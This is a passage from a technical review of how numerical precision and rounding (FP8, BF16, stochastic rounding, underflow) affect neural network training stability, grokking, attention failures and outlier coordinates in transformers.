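A rough calculation shows why such noise can stop training. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The distance shrinks as long as ηλ is below 2. With noise, the condition for the most curved direction becomes

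|1 − ηλ| + ηλ‖ζ‖ ≤ 1.

If ‖ζ‖ is 0.5, the limit on ηλ falls from 2 to 1.33. Training often increases the curvature until ηλ is close to 2, so moderate noise could destabilize a run. This limit assumes the worst case, in which the noise always points in the most harmful direction, and it applies to plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

To measure the noise, Su and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network on random inputs. They trained it once in FP32 and recorded the gradients, then trained it again in 8 bits from the same initial weights and data. The estimated ‖ζ‖ fell at first and later rose, and the loss diverged once ‖ζ‖ reached about 2. The cosine of the angle between the 8-bit and FP32 gradients fell over several thousand steps and settled near zero, meaning the two were almost perpendicular.

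These figures probably overstate the rounding error, because the FP32 gradients came from a separate run and the weights of the two runs drift apart during training. Once the weights differ, the gradients would differ even if the 8-bit run computed them without rounding error.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Su and colleagues took an 8-bit run that diverged around step 5,090 and reran the last part from saved states. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, as did rounding only in the forward pass. Making either change at step 5,080 only delayed it, because rounding had already moved the weights to a point from which even FP32 training diverged.

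Developers discard runs that break down, so the noise in successful runs matters more for learned representations. Noise too weak to stop training could still favour some solutions over others, but this is an inference that the experiments did not test.

### The role of layer normalization

Su and colleagues traced much of the bias to layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight. These weights are often nearly equal, which causes problems in E4M3.

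A block might contain the weights 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. The microscaling rule multiplies them by 512, the power of two that brings the largest value to between 256 and 512. The weights become roughly 459, 459, 452, 453 and 463. All of them exceed 448, the largest E4M3 value, so the software sets them to 448. This corresponds to 0.875, so all five weights are now too small and the differences between them are lost.

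In the small network, nearly all the layer-normalization weights sometimes overflowed. In the language models, some normalization layers never overflowed, while others did so suddenly. About 1% of activations also overflowed in the small network, and about 0.5% did in the language models.

Halving the scale factors did not prevent the breakdown, so overflow can't be the whole explanation. In the example, a factor of 256 puts the five weights between 226 and 232, and E4M3 rounds them all to 224, which again corresponds to 0.875. The format is therefore too coarse to tell these weights apart even without overflow, which suggests why the breakdown persisted. Leaving the normalization weights unrounded only delayed the breakdown, and Su and colleagues suspect that errors in the activations were the remaining cause.

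DeepSeek and NVIDIA keep normalization in wider formats, so their recipes avoid this fault. Su and colleagues also stabilized their language models by keeping activations and normalization in BF16. With E4M3 weights, seven such models of 160 to 540 million parameters finished training within 0.002 of the BF16 loss.

Each normalization weight scales one coordinate of the next layer's input, so making a whole block of these weights equal could change how the network uses its coordinates. The next weight matrix multiplies the same coordinates and can restore the differences during training, but it is unknown whether it does.

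### Stability with fewer mantissa bits

Even BF16 can make training less stable. *To FP8 and Back Again* reports training a small GPT-2 model repeatedly in each of two formats, changing only the random seed between runs in the same format. In the first 5% of training, 18 of 188 BF16 runs diverged, compared with none of 70 runs in TF32, an NVIDIA format with three more mantissa bits. If TF32 runs diverged as often as BF16 runs, the chance of seeing none diverge in 70 would be about one in a thousand. Su and colleagues cite this result as a comparison between FP8 and BF16, but it compares BF16 with TF32.

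The paper also introduces a warning signal for instability. It takes the model's logits y for the last token and searches for the small change z that raises the loss f the most, where each component of z may be at most 0.0005 × (|y| + 1). The "sharpness" is then

100 × (f(y + z) − f(y)) / (1 + f(y)).

The following values come from 7-billion-parameter models with eight exponent bits and different numbers of mantissa bits:

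| Mantissa bits | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.209 | 1.306 | 1.927 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.734 | 1.439 |
| 5 | 0.191 | 0.352 | 0.628 |
| 6 | 0.191 | 0.229 | 0.248 |
| 7 (BF16) | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.215 |

The runs with three and four mantissa bits diverged. The run with five did not, but its sharpness tripled while its loss still looked normal. In a smaller, 120-million-parameter model, five mantissa bits led to more frequent loss spikes than BF16, especially at ten times the usual learning rate. Switching the three-mantissa-bit run back to BF16 lowered its sharpness almost to the BF16 level.

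The measure's name is a little misleading, because it changes the logits rather than the weights. The permitted change grows with the logits, so a model with larger logits can score higher without being in a more curved region of the loss. The simulation is also harsher than real FP8 training. It deletes the surplus mantissa bits, which can only move numbers towards zero, whereas rounding to the nearest value causes errors in both directions.

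Two experiments used real FP8 arithmetic with the software from *FP8-LM*. A 120-million-parameter Llama model trained on carefully filtered web pages converged as fast in FP8 as in BF16. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different collection of web text, fell behind its BF16 version and did not catch up even with six times as many steps. The paper suggests that FP8 may work less well with less clean data. But the models also differed in architecture, so the cause is unclear.

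### Lost updates

Rounding can also erase an update completely. The next BF16 value above 1.0 is about 1.0078. If the optimizer adds 0.001 to a BF16 weight of 1.0, the result, 1.001, rounds back to 1.0. Repeating the update doesn't change the weight, because each addition starts from 1.0 again and is rounded away.

*Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identifies these lost updates as the main obstacle to training entirely in 16 bits. Rounding discards small updates but keeps large ones, so a weight that needs many small updates in the same direction may never change.

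Master weights solve the problem because FP32 values near 1.0 are only about 0.0000001 apart. After four updates of 0.001, the master weight reaches 1.004, which is past the midpoint between 1.0 and 1.0078, so the BF16 copy rounds up to 1.0078. An E4M3 copy without a scale factor would take 63 updates to change, because its next value is 1.125. Lost updates may also explain why FP8 master weights raised the loss in Peng and colleagues' experiments.

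The forward pass still uses the rounded copy, which can lag behind the master weights. This matters most when updates are tiny, as in reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from scores for its own answers. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) describes systems that keep FP32 master weights but generate answers with a BF16 copy. The log-probabilities of a token under the two sets of weights came to differ by 0.10 to 0.45. Developers usually monitor a different mismatch, between the training software and the software that generates answers, and it stayed near 0.01.

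*Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that after four optimizer steps, 1.16% of the weights had changed in BF16 and 9.21% in FP16. This eightfold difference matches the difference in spacing between the two formats' values. The BF16 models learned more slowly at first but usually caught up on mathematics tests later in training, which suggests that the lost updates mainly delayed learning.

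### Stochastic rounding

Stochastic rounding, which NVIDIA uses for gradients in its 4-bit training, can also rescue small weight updates without a more precise copy. It rounds a number up with a probability equal to its position between the two neighbouring values. For 1.001, this probability is

0.001 / 0.0078 ≈ 13%.

The weight therefore jumps by 0.0078 about 13% of the time and otherwise stays at 1.0, so the average change is exactly 0.001. After 100 such updates, the weight is 1.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. With rounding to the nearest value, it would still be 1.0.

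Stochastic rounding is correct on average, but a weight can still stall in a single run. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) gives the example of a weight that must move from 0 to 1, two neighbouring values in the number format. It receives two updates of 1/2, followed by tiny updates of size ε. With exact arithmetic, the weight reaches 1 in two steps. With stochastic rounding, it does so within two steps three-quarters of the time, and otherwise needs about 1/ε more steps. Such delays are a danger late in training, when a falling learning rate makes all updates small.

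Ozkara and colleagues therefore recommend a higher learning rate with stochastic rounding. Earlier attempts used the same settings as ordinary mixed-precision training and produced worse models. With adjusted settings, the team trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters entirely in BF16. Compared with training that keeps FP32 master weights, they report lower perplexity, up to 1.54 times the speed and 30% less memory.

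*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found an interaction between rounding and the learning rate when fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With nearest rounding and no master weights, the best learning rate was higher than in FP32, apparently because larger updates are less likely to be rounded away. With stochastic rounding, it was the same as in FP32. Some of the difference between two models trained in different formats with the same learning rate may therefore arise because that rate suits only one of them.

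#### A preference for some solutions

Ozkara and colleagues also prove that stochastic rounding changes which solutions training prefers. Gradient descent with learning rate α and stochastically rounded weights behaves, on average, as if it were minimizing

F(x) + (α/4) ‖∇F(x)‖² + (α/4) E‖ξ(x)‖²,

where F is the original loss and ξ is the rounding error divided by the learning rate. The middle term exists without rounding too. For very small learning rates, it vanishes and the last term becomes

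¼ Σ Δᵢ |∂F/∂xᵢ|,

where Δᵢ is the gap between representable values around weight i. Training thus avoids places where the loss is steep and the format is coarse. The penalty is strongest for large weights, where these gaps are widest.

This penalty adds up the slopes for individual weights, so rotating the coordinate system of the weights would change it, unlike an ordinary squared gradient. One could infer that stochastic rounding gives individual coordinates a special role, which might carry over to the activations. But the theorem covers plain gradient descent with weights stored in the rounded format, so it does not cover FP8 recipes with FP32 master weights.

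### Effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat low precision as a reduction in the size of the network. They propose that a model with N parameters and P-bit weights reaches the same loss as a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. Their experiments gave γ ≈ 2.67. At 8 bits, e^(−8/2.67) is about 0.05, so a model with a billion parameters would perform like one with 950 million. At 4 bits, it would perform like one with about 780 million. These values are rough, partly because the actual fit included an offset that the printed formula omits. Rounding the activations and the stored attention data adds a similar factor for each.

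Making a model 5% smaller barely raises its loss. With the constants Kumar and colleagues fitted, the billion-parameter model's predicted loss rises by less than 0.004 nats at 8 bits and by about 0.02 nats at 4 bits. They fitted the law to small models, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters, and warn against relying on the exact constants.

They also used integer formats and rounded only in the forward pass, so the law does not account for the gradient errors that Su and colleagues studied. A smaller set of floating-point runs at 4 to 32 bits followed the same general trend, with slightly lower losses.

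The effective parameter count summarizes the loss and can't be used to tell how rounding affected the model internally. An 8-bit model with an effective count of 95% might have lost 5% of its features, but it might also represent the same features less accurately or compute with more noise.

### Memorization capacity

A more direct way to measure what weights can store is to train a network on random data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, generated sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token has 11 bits of information, so a sequence has 704. The tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them.

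A model that predicts a sequence well can be used to encode it in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has memorized. Morris and colleagues gave each model more and more sequences until the total memorized stopped growing, and took this plateau as the model's capacity.

Across 16 small GPT-2-style models, the largest with just under 7 million parameters, the average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter in BF16 and 3.83 in FP32. Capacity was higher in FP32 for all 16 models, but by only 9% on average. FP32 uses twice as many bits as BF16, so most of the extra bits evidently do not store training data.

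There were no FP8 runs, and extrapolating to them is risky. An E4M3 number has 253 possible values and can hold almost 8 bits, well above the 3.5 that the models used. An E2M1 number has fifteen possible values and can hold at most 3.9 bits, which leaves little to spare. This suggests that storage space is a more serious constraint in 4-bit training than in FP8, though it doesn't show how well an optimizer can use the space.

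Random sequences also contain nothing to generalize from, so the experiment measures how much a model can store, not which features it learns. On real text, models memorized individual examples until they reached their capacity, and only then did their predictions on new text begin to improve. A format that lowers capacity might therefore lead a network to learn general patterns slightly earlier. This would hardly matter for large language models. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can memorize about 3.5 gigabytes, while its training text takes up around 7 terabytes.

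### Does longer training make a network depend on finer digits?

If the weights store information in finer digits as training continues, low-precision training should do more damage in longer runs. Most of the evidence on this comes from post-training quantization of models trained in 16 or 32 bits.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, rounded the weights of Pythia models at 20 points during their training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and saw up to 206 billion tokens. With N parameters, D training tokens and P bits per weight, rounding raised the loss by approximately

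0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50).

Doubling the number of tokens therefore increases the damage by 44%, while doubling the number of parameters reduces it by 15%. For the largest model after its 206 billion training tokens, the formula gives damage of about 0.04 nats at 4 bits and less than 0.001 at 8 bits. The dispute therefore matters much more for 4-bit formats than for FP8.

Ouyang and colleagues explain the trend by how much the weights change during training. Early on, the weights change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the network has to tolerate errors of that size. Later, they change only in the third or fourth decimal place, and rounding changes them more than training does. On this account, the network increasingly relies on precision to keep improving.

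They also trained two models with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1. Both performed about as well as BF16 models at first but later fell behind, the smaller one sooner. This evidence comes from low-precision training itself, though with a far coarser format than FP8.

Kumar and colleagues also found that rounding does more harm to models trained on more data. For their smallest models, more training eventually made the rounded versions worse.

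*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) attributes much of this trend to the learning rate. In most training runs, the learning rate falls as the number of tokens grows, so it is hard to tell which causes the sensitivity. The two can be separated in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, because its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. Its sensitivity to 4-bit rounding rose early on, then hardly changed until the learning rate began to fall, at which point the sensitivity rose sharply.

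Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The resulting models were about equally sensitive to rounding. They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning-rate schedules. Sensitivity grew with the number of tokens when the rate fell gradually throughout training, as in the original experiment. When the rate stayed constant and fell only at the end, sensitivity grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

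Kumar and colleagues had tested a different learning-rate schedule and found the same growth. But the learning rate declined steadily in that schedule too, so they could not separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the data.

The curvature of the loss may explain this. If rounding adds a small random error with variance σ² to every weight near a minimum, the loss rises by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. In the 160-million-parameter model, the trace barely changed while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell, and the sensitivity to rounding followed a similar pattern. Higher peak learning rates led to flatter regions of the loss and less damage from rounding.

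The learning-rate account is better supported, because it rests on experiments that vary the schedule and the amount of data separately. Longer training still has some effect, since sensitivity rose slightly even at a constant learning rate. Both sides agree that a finished model is more sensitive than a half-trained one. NVIDIA's 4-bit run is consistent with the learning-rate account, because its gap to FP8 widened as the learning rate fell.

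Kumar and colleagues speculate that networks may build later features out of earlier ones, so an error in a basic feature would damage everything that depends on it, and this dependence would grow with training. They draw on simple mathematical tasks in which networks do learn in such stages. Higher curvature could also explain the growing sensitivity to errors, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

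They also found that rounding after training raised the loss less in models trained at lower precision, and concluded that training had made the weights more robust. Part of this advantage comes from how they measured it. The loss of a model trained at low precision already includes some rounding error, so further rounding adds less. Any remaining advantage would mean that low-precision training leads to different weights, but those weights could still represent the same features.

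## Cases in which rounding determined what a network learned

In three cases, researchers have traced what a network learned, or failed to learn, to a particular rounding error. The errors occurred in the loss calculation of small classifiers, in a network without activation functions, and in the attention layers of a BF16 language model. The researchers did not compare the features of matched FP8 and BF16 models in any of these cases.

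### Grokking and the softmax

Some networks memorize their training examples quickly and learn to generalize only much later, which researchers call grokking. A standard example is addition modulo 113, in which the network must give the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers below 113 is divided by 113. The network might train on 40% of the 12,769 possible pairs and be tested on the rest. With so little data, networks usually generalize only with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that without weight decay, rounding stops the learning too early.

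The network gives each possible answer a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If z_t is the logit of the correct answer and z_j are the others, the loss depends only on the margin m between them:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = z_t − log Σ e^(z_j).

When the margin m is 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004. The next FP32 number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1. The loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the correct answer's logit. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the software calculates them without first adding them to 1. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

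Memorization leads directly to such large margins. Once a network gets every training example right, scaling up all its logits by the same factor lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Many networks can do this by enlarging their weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this scaling direction reached 0.9.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units and no weight decay, and varied the precision of the softmax. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy began to rise, even in FP64. With somewhat more training data, test accuracy rose until collapse set in, which happened earliest in FP16, later in FP32 and latest in FP64.

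Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1 / (1 − x) for negative ones. With this "StableMax", the network generalized without weight decay after training on 40% of the pairs. Its output weights consisted mainly of a few periodic patterns, like those earlier researchers had found in networks trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues call this finding about the weights very superficial, but it suggests that avoiding collapse let the network learn the usual features for this task.

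#### Separating rounding from the choice of loss

StableMax is a different loss function, so its success could have causes other than the absence of rounding errors. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test. The standard software calculates the gradient for the correct logit as 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) − 1. The paper instead uses −e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)), which is the same in exact arithmetic but does not round to zero when the margin m is large.

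Small networks were trained on a² + b² modulo 97 in FP32, without weight decay. The standard and corrected versions performed alike until test accuracy reached 61%, when the margins hit the FP32 limit. The standard version then fell to 23%, while the corrected one rose to 85%. The two versions differ only in rounding, so rounding must have caused the difference.

With weight decay, the damage is much smaller. The following results are for a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31, with the usual Adam settings:

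| Precision of the logits | Margin at which the gradient vanishes | Test accuracy, standard | Test accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.5 | 93.3% ± 7.4 | 100.0% ± 0.1 |
| FP32 | 16.6 | 94.3% ± 5.4 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |
| FP64 | 36.7 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 100.0% ± 0.0 |

BF16 reaches its limit at a far smaller margin than FP32, yet the two do about equally well on the test.

Rounding also does not explain why generalization comes late in the first place. Prieto and colleagues built an optimizer that removes the part of the gradient g that merely rescales the weights θ:

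g_⊥ = g − ((θ · g) / (θ · θ)) θ.

A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no initial phase of pure memorization. The delay therefore seems to come from logit growth, which would also happen in exact arithmetic, though rounding can then make the delay permanent.

#### Growing activations and loss spikes

Softmax collapse can also distort a network's activations. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the logits of an example add up to zero, so they never move the average of the output layer's weight vectors. After collapse, the gradient for the correct answer is missing and the sum is no longer zero. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that the average weight vector then drifts in the direction opposite to the average activation vector. This drift pushes the average activation further away from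 the weights, and both averages can grow exponentially. The activations for all inputs come to share a large component that carries no information about the input's class.

The growth can end in a loss spike. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which becomes tiny while the gradients are near zero. When an example's margin falls back below the limit, its gradient reappears and Adam turns it into an update about 50 times as large as the previous one. Calculating only the loss in FP64 eliminated the spikes.

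These spikes, which are caused by rounding error, can help or hinder generalization depending on the rest of the training setup. In modular division, test accuracy rose with each spike and eventually reached 100%. But when weight decay already controlled the size of the weights, Barron and colleagues found that the spikes slowed and worsened learning.

#### Softmax collapse in language models

Liu and colleagues also found softmax collapse in a language model with 110 million parameters. Of roughly 130,000 tokens in each training step, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. Many were highly predictable, such as the "org" in "example.org". After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 when the loss was calculated in FP32 and 498 when it was calculated in FP64. Rounding seems to have kept the logits smaller here, the opposite of its effect in the small classifiers. Liu and colleagues suspect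 this is because word frequencies are very unequal, which already pulls the output weights in a common direction.

These collapsed tokens probably have little direct effect on what a language model learns. Each one loses a gradient smaller than 0.0000001, while less predictable tokens in the same batch supply far larger gradients. In modular addition, however, almost every example can reach the limit at about the same time. Barron and colleagues consider such extreme margins uncommon in large-scale training. With StableMax, which avoids collapse, GPT-2 small's top-5 accuracy (how often the correct token is among the model's five best guesses) fell from 60.5% to 51.9%.

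FP8 training does not usually make collapse more likely, because the output head and the loss stay in wider formats. If a developer calculated the softmax in E4M3, the correct answer's gradient would vanish at a margin of about 2.8, when that answer's probability is only 94%. BF16 logits are a more realistic risk, but an FP8 model and its BF16 counterpart would normally share it.

Barron and colleagues describe a related error in distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities. They started the student as an exact copy of the teacher, so training should not have changed it. In BF16, rounding left a gradient of about 0.001, which Adam amplified until the student drifted away from the teacher and lost accuracy. With their corrected calculation, the student did not change. In practice, students rarely match their teachers this closely.

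### A linear network that computes with underflow

A network made only of linear layers should be no more powerful than a single linear layer, because the product of several matrices is another matrix. Networks normally avoid this limit with an activation function such as ReLU between layers. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that avoided it without an activation function, by exploiting underflow.

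The smallest positive FP32 number, excluding subnormals, is u = 2⁻¹²⁶. The TensorFlow library disabled subnormals for most operations, so any result smaller in magnitude than u became zero. This made addition nonlinear at this scale. For example, the exact sum of 2.5u, −1.6u and u is 1.9u. Adding the first two first gives 0.9u, which becomes zero, so the final result is u. Adding the last two first gives −0.6u, which also becomes zero, so the final result is 2.5u.

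One network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and had two hidden layers of 512 units. Its code divided the first layer's activations by 2¹²⁵, which brought them close to the underflow limit, and multiplied the final outputs by 2¹²⁵ to restore their normal size. Activations between −0.5 and 0.5 before the division became zero, and those outside that range remained nonzero. Underflow thus acted like an activation function with a dead zone around zero.

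OpenAI trained this network with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves towards those that improve the result. It needs only the network's actual outputs, which include the effects of underflow. The results were:

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with activations near underflow | more than 99% | 96.7% |

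A truly linear classifier has no obvious way to close this gap, which OpenAI attributes to features that combine the inputs nonlinearly. The two rows differ in training method and apparently also in activation scale, so they do not show how well backpropagation would work near the underflow limit.

#### Could gradient training find such a solution?

OpenAI expected that using backpropagation to train a network to exploit underflow would be difficult or impossible. Backpropagation uses the derivatives of the intended operations, and the derivative of dividing by 2¹²⁵ is the same whether or not the result underflows. The gradients therefore contain no direct information about where an activation would underflow to zero.

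Learning to use rounding for computation may be difficult but not impossible. The forward pass uses the rounded activations, so underflow affects the loss and the gradient at the output even if the derivatives of the individual operations ignore it. The backward pass in FP8 and 4-bit training also ignores rounding, and networks still learn to tolerate the errors. However, tolerating rounding is easier than computing with it, and a transformer has much less need for rounding as a source of nonlinearity because its activation functions and attention are already nonlinear.

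Underflow is also rare in a well-scaled FP8 tensor. If the largest value is scaled to 448, only values below about two millionths of it round to zero. Many more values can underflow in NVFP4, where anything below roughly 4% of the largest number in its block rounds to zero. If a language model did learn to use underflow as an activation function, it would more likely happen in 4-bit training than in FP8.

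*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) applies OpenAI's idea to a language model with int8 weights and integer activations. The model has no activation functions and gets its nonlinearity from clipping, which sets any sum above the largest int8 value to that value. Like OpenAI's work, the paper uses evolution strategies rather than backpropagation, so it doesn't show whether gradient training would find such a solution.

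### A language model that BF16 attention derailed

For more than two years, users of a popular GPT-2 training program reported that the loss exploded after several thousand steps if they combined BF16 with flash attention, which calculates attention in small blocks to save memory. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced this failure to its source in a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They ran the forward pass in BF16 and the backward pass in FP32. They also recorded the order of the data in a failed run and reused it in later experiments, so that random differences in the data could not affect the outcome.

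An attention head compares the current token with itself and earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. Qiu and Yao changed one part of the calculation at a time:

- Calculating attention all at once rather than in blocks did not prevent the failure.
- Using flash attention only in the second layer still caused it, while replacing it only there prevented it.
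- Calculating the outputs of six heads in that layer in FP32 prevented it.
- Calculating only the products of attention weights and values in FP32 also prevented it.

These tests locate the error in a single multiplication. To explain how such a small error could ruin a model, Qiu and Yao examined its effect on the weight updates.

#### Why the errors added up

The backward pass uses the head's output to calculate a number δ for each token. An error in δ changes the gradient of the head's query weights, which help to determine the scores. Summed over all tokens T, the difference between the exact and the low-precision gradient is

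α Σ (δ_low[T] − δ_exact[T]) × k[T]ᵀ x[T],

where α is a constant, x[T] is the token's input vector and k[T] is a weighted average of the "key" vectors against which the head compares it. Each product k[T]ᵀ x[T] is a matrix of rank 1, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

Qiu and Yao found that these matrices looked much alike for different tokens and at different training steps, with the same input coordinates standing out, such as 546 and 678. If the matrices had pointed in unrelated directions, their errors would largely have cancelled. The errors in δ also had a consistent sign, and their sum was positive throughout the hundred steps around the point Qiu and Yao examined. Training therefore kept pushing the query weights in nearly the same direction, and the weights' operator norm, also called the spectral norm, grew until the loss exploded.

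#### Where the bias came from

Rounding to the nearest value is normally as likely to raise a number as to lower it. The exception here arose when several tokens tied for the highest score. Before normalization, the software gives each tied token a weight of exactly 1, so it adds their values without scaling them down. These values were mostly negative in the coordinates that caused most of the trouble.

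Suppose two such values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so it often falls exactly halfway between two of them. Other tokens with small weights then add small negative amounts, which push the sum past the halfway point, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one example, −4.70399 became −4.71875. When the sum of the two large values is already a BF16 number, rounding removes the small extra amounts, which makes the result too high, but usually by much less. So on average, the output is too negative.

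The gradient in these coordinates was usually negative too. Multiplying it by a negative error gives a positive error in δ, which explains the consistent sign.

#### Testing the explanation

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same number from all the scores does not change the result of a softmax. The standard software subtracts the highest score, so tokens tied for the highest score each get a weight of exactly 1 before normalization. Qiu and Yao subtracted a larger number when there was a tie, so that all these weights were below 1.

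With this change, the model trained under two optimizers for 600,000 steps without the loss exploding. A larger GPT-2 model trained stably for 100,000 steps. This is strong evidence that tied scores led to the failure through rounding. The evidence for the later steps of the explanation comes more from measurements over a short period before the explosion, some of them for individual tokens.

Qiu and Yao also found tied scores and similar rank-1 matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, a finished model that had not failed. They present these patterns as a sign that the conditions for the failure are not unique to GPT-2, but they do not predict that Llama would fail.

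#### What carries over to FP8

This case is the closest to ordinary language-model training, but the model broke down rather than learning different features. A weaker bias might leave an extra component in the query weights of a model that trains successfully, but the experiments did not test this. Qiu and Yao say that FP8 needs further investigation.

FP8 recipes usually leave attention scores in wider formats, so this error could affect both an FP8 model and its BF16 counterpart, and would not by itself make their features differ. FP8 adds its own rounding errors in the linear layers. These would build up in a similar way only if they favoured one direction and the inputs resembled each other across tokens. Su and colleagues observed normalization weights overflowing, which shows that rounding to FP8 can be biased. It is unknown whether such a bias combines with similar inputs in current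 recipes.

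## Does finite precision make some coordinates special?

Rounding acts on each number separately, so its effect on a vector depends on the coordinates in which the network stores that vector. Some researchers have therefore suspected that rounding gives individual coordinates of the residual stream a special role. Experiments with 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic suggest that the Adam optimizer causes this instead. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with FP8, where rounding is much coarser.

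### Why coordinates should be arbitrary

A transformer layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices, and other matrices produce the output that it adds back. Let x be the stream's vector, W a matrix that reads from it and R a rotation matrix. If the stream carries Rx instead of x, the opposite rotation can go into the weights:

(W Rᵀ)(R x) = W x, because RᵀR is the identity matrix.

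The layer then computes exactly what it did before. If each matrix V that writes to the stream becomes RV, the next layer also receives a rotated vector. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) lists what has to change: the input embedding, the matrices at the start and end of each layer, and the output embedding. The rotated network gives the same output as the original for every input, but its residual stream contains different numbers.

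If no set of coordinates is better than another, a feature should usually point in a random direction. It then adds about 1/√d of its strength to each of d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of strength 100 would add only about 2.8 to a typical coordinate.

Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times as large as those in any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

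### Kurtosis as a test

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis. For the coordinates xᵢ of one token's activation vector, with average μ,

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few large values because it uses the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. If all 1,280 coordinates come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, the kurtosis is about 3. Changing one coordinate to 20 raises it to about 74.

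We would also expect a value of 3 without a privileged basis. A standard way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian distribution and then rescale the vector. An activation vector is a sum of features, and a sum of Gaussian numbers is Gaussian. So if every feature has a random direction, the activation vector's coordinates should look Gaussian.

In the Anthropic model, the kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The outliers were therefore specific to the model's own coordinates, not a general property of the data's shape.

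A kurtosis well above 3 indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that there is none, because the feature strengths could themselves be Gaussian. Coordinates can also differ in what they respond to without differing much in size.

### The finite-precision hypothesis and the rotation experiments

Elhage and colleagues credit Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein with the idea that floating-point rounding might explain the outliers. Suppose a large feature of strength 256 and a small one of strength 0.9 share a coordinate. Their sum, 256.9, rounds to 256 in BF16, and the small feature is lost. In a coordinate without the large feature, 0.9 would round to 0.898, an error of 0.2%. A network might therefore do better by keeping its large features in a few separate coordinates.

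Layer normalization was another suspect. The standard version subtracts the average of all the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned weight, so it does depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a form of RMSNorm that does not:

output = α x / RMS(x),

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of the coordinates and α is a single learned number. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, even more heavy-tailed. Standard layer normalization was therefore not needed to produce the outliers.

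The replacement also made the next test possible. In exact arithmetic, rotating this model would not change its output, so any change in the loss had to come from rounding.

#### Rotating the finished model

Elhage and colleagues multiplied the trained model's matrices by random rotations, as in the argument above. If the model had relied on outlier coordinates to protect small features, a rotation would have mixed large and small values again and noticeably raised the loss. The loss rose on average, but the increase was tiny compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats and much smaller than the differences between random seeds.

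This is good evidence that outlier coordinates did not help the forward pass. But rounding could still have produced them during training, for example through the gradients, whose values also span many orders of magnitude.

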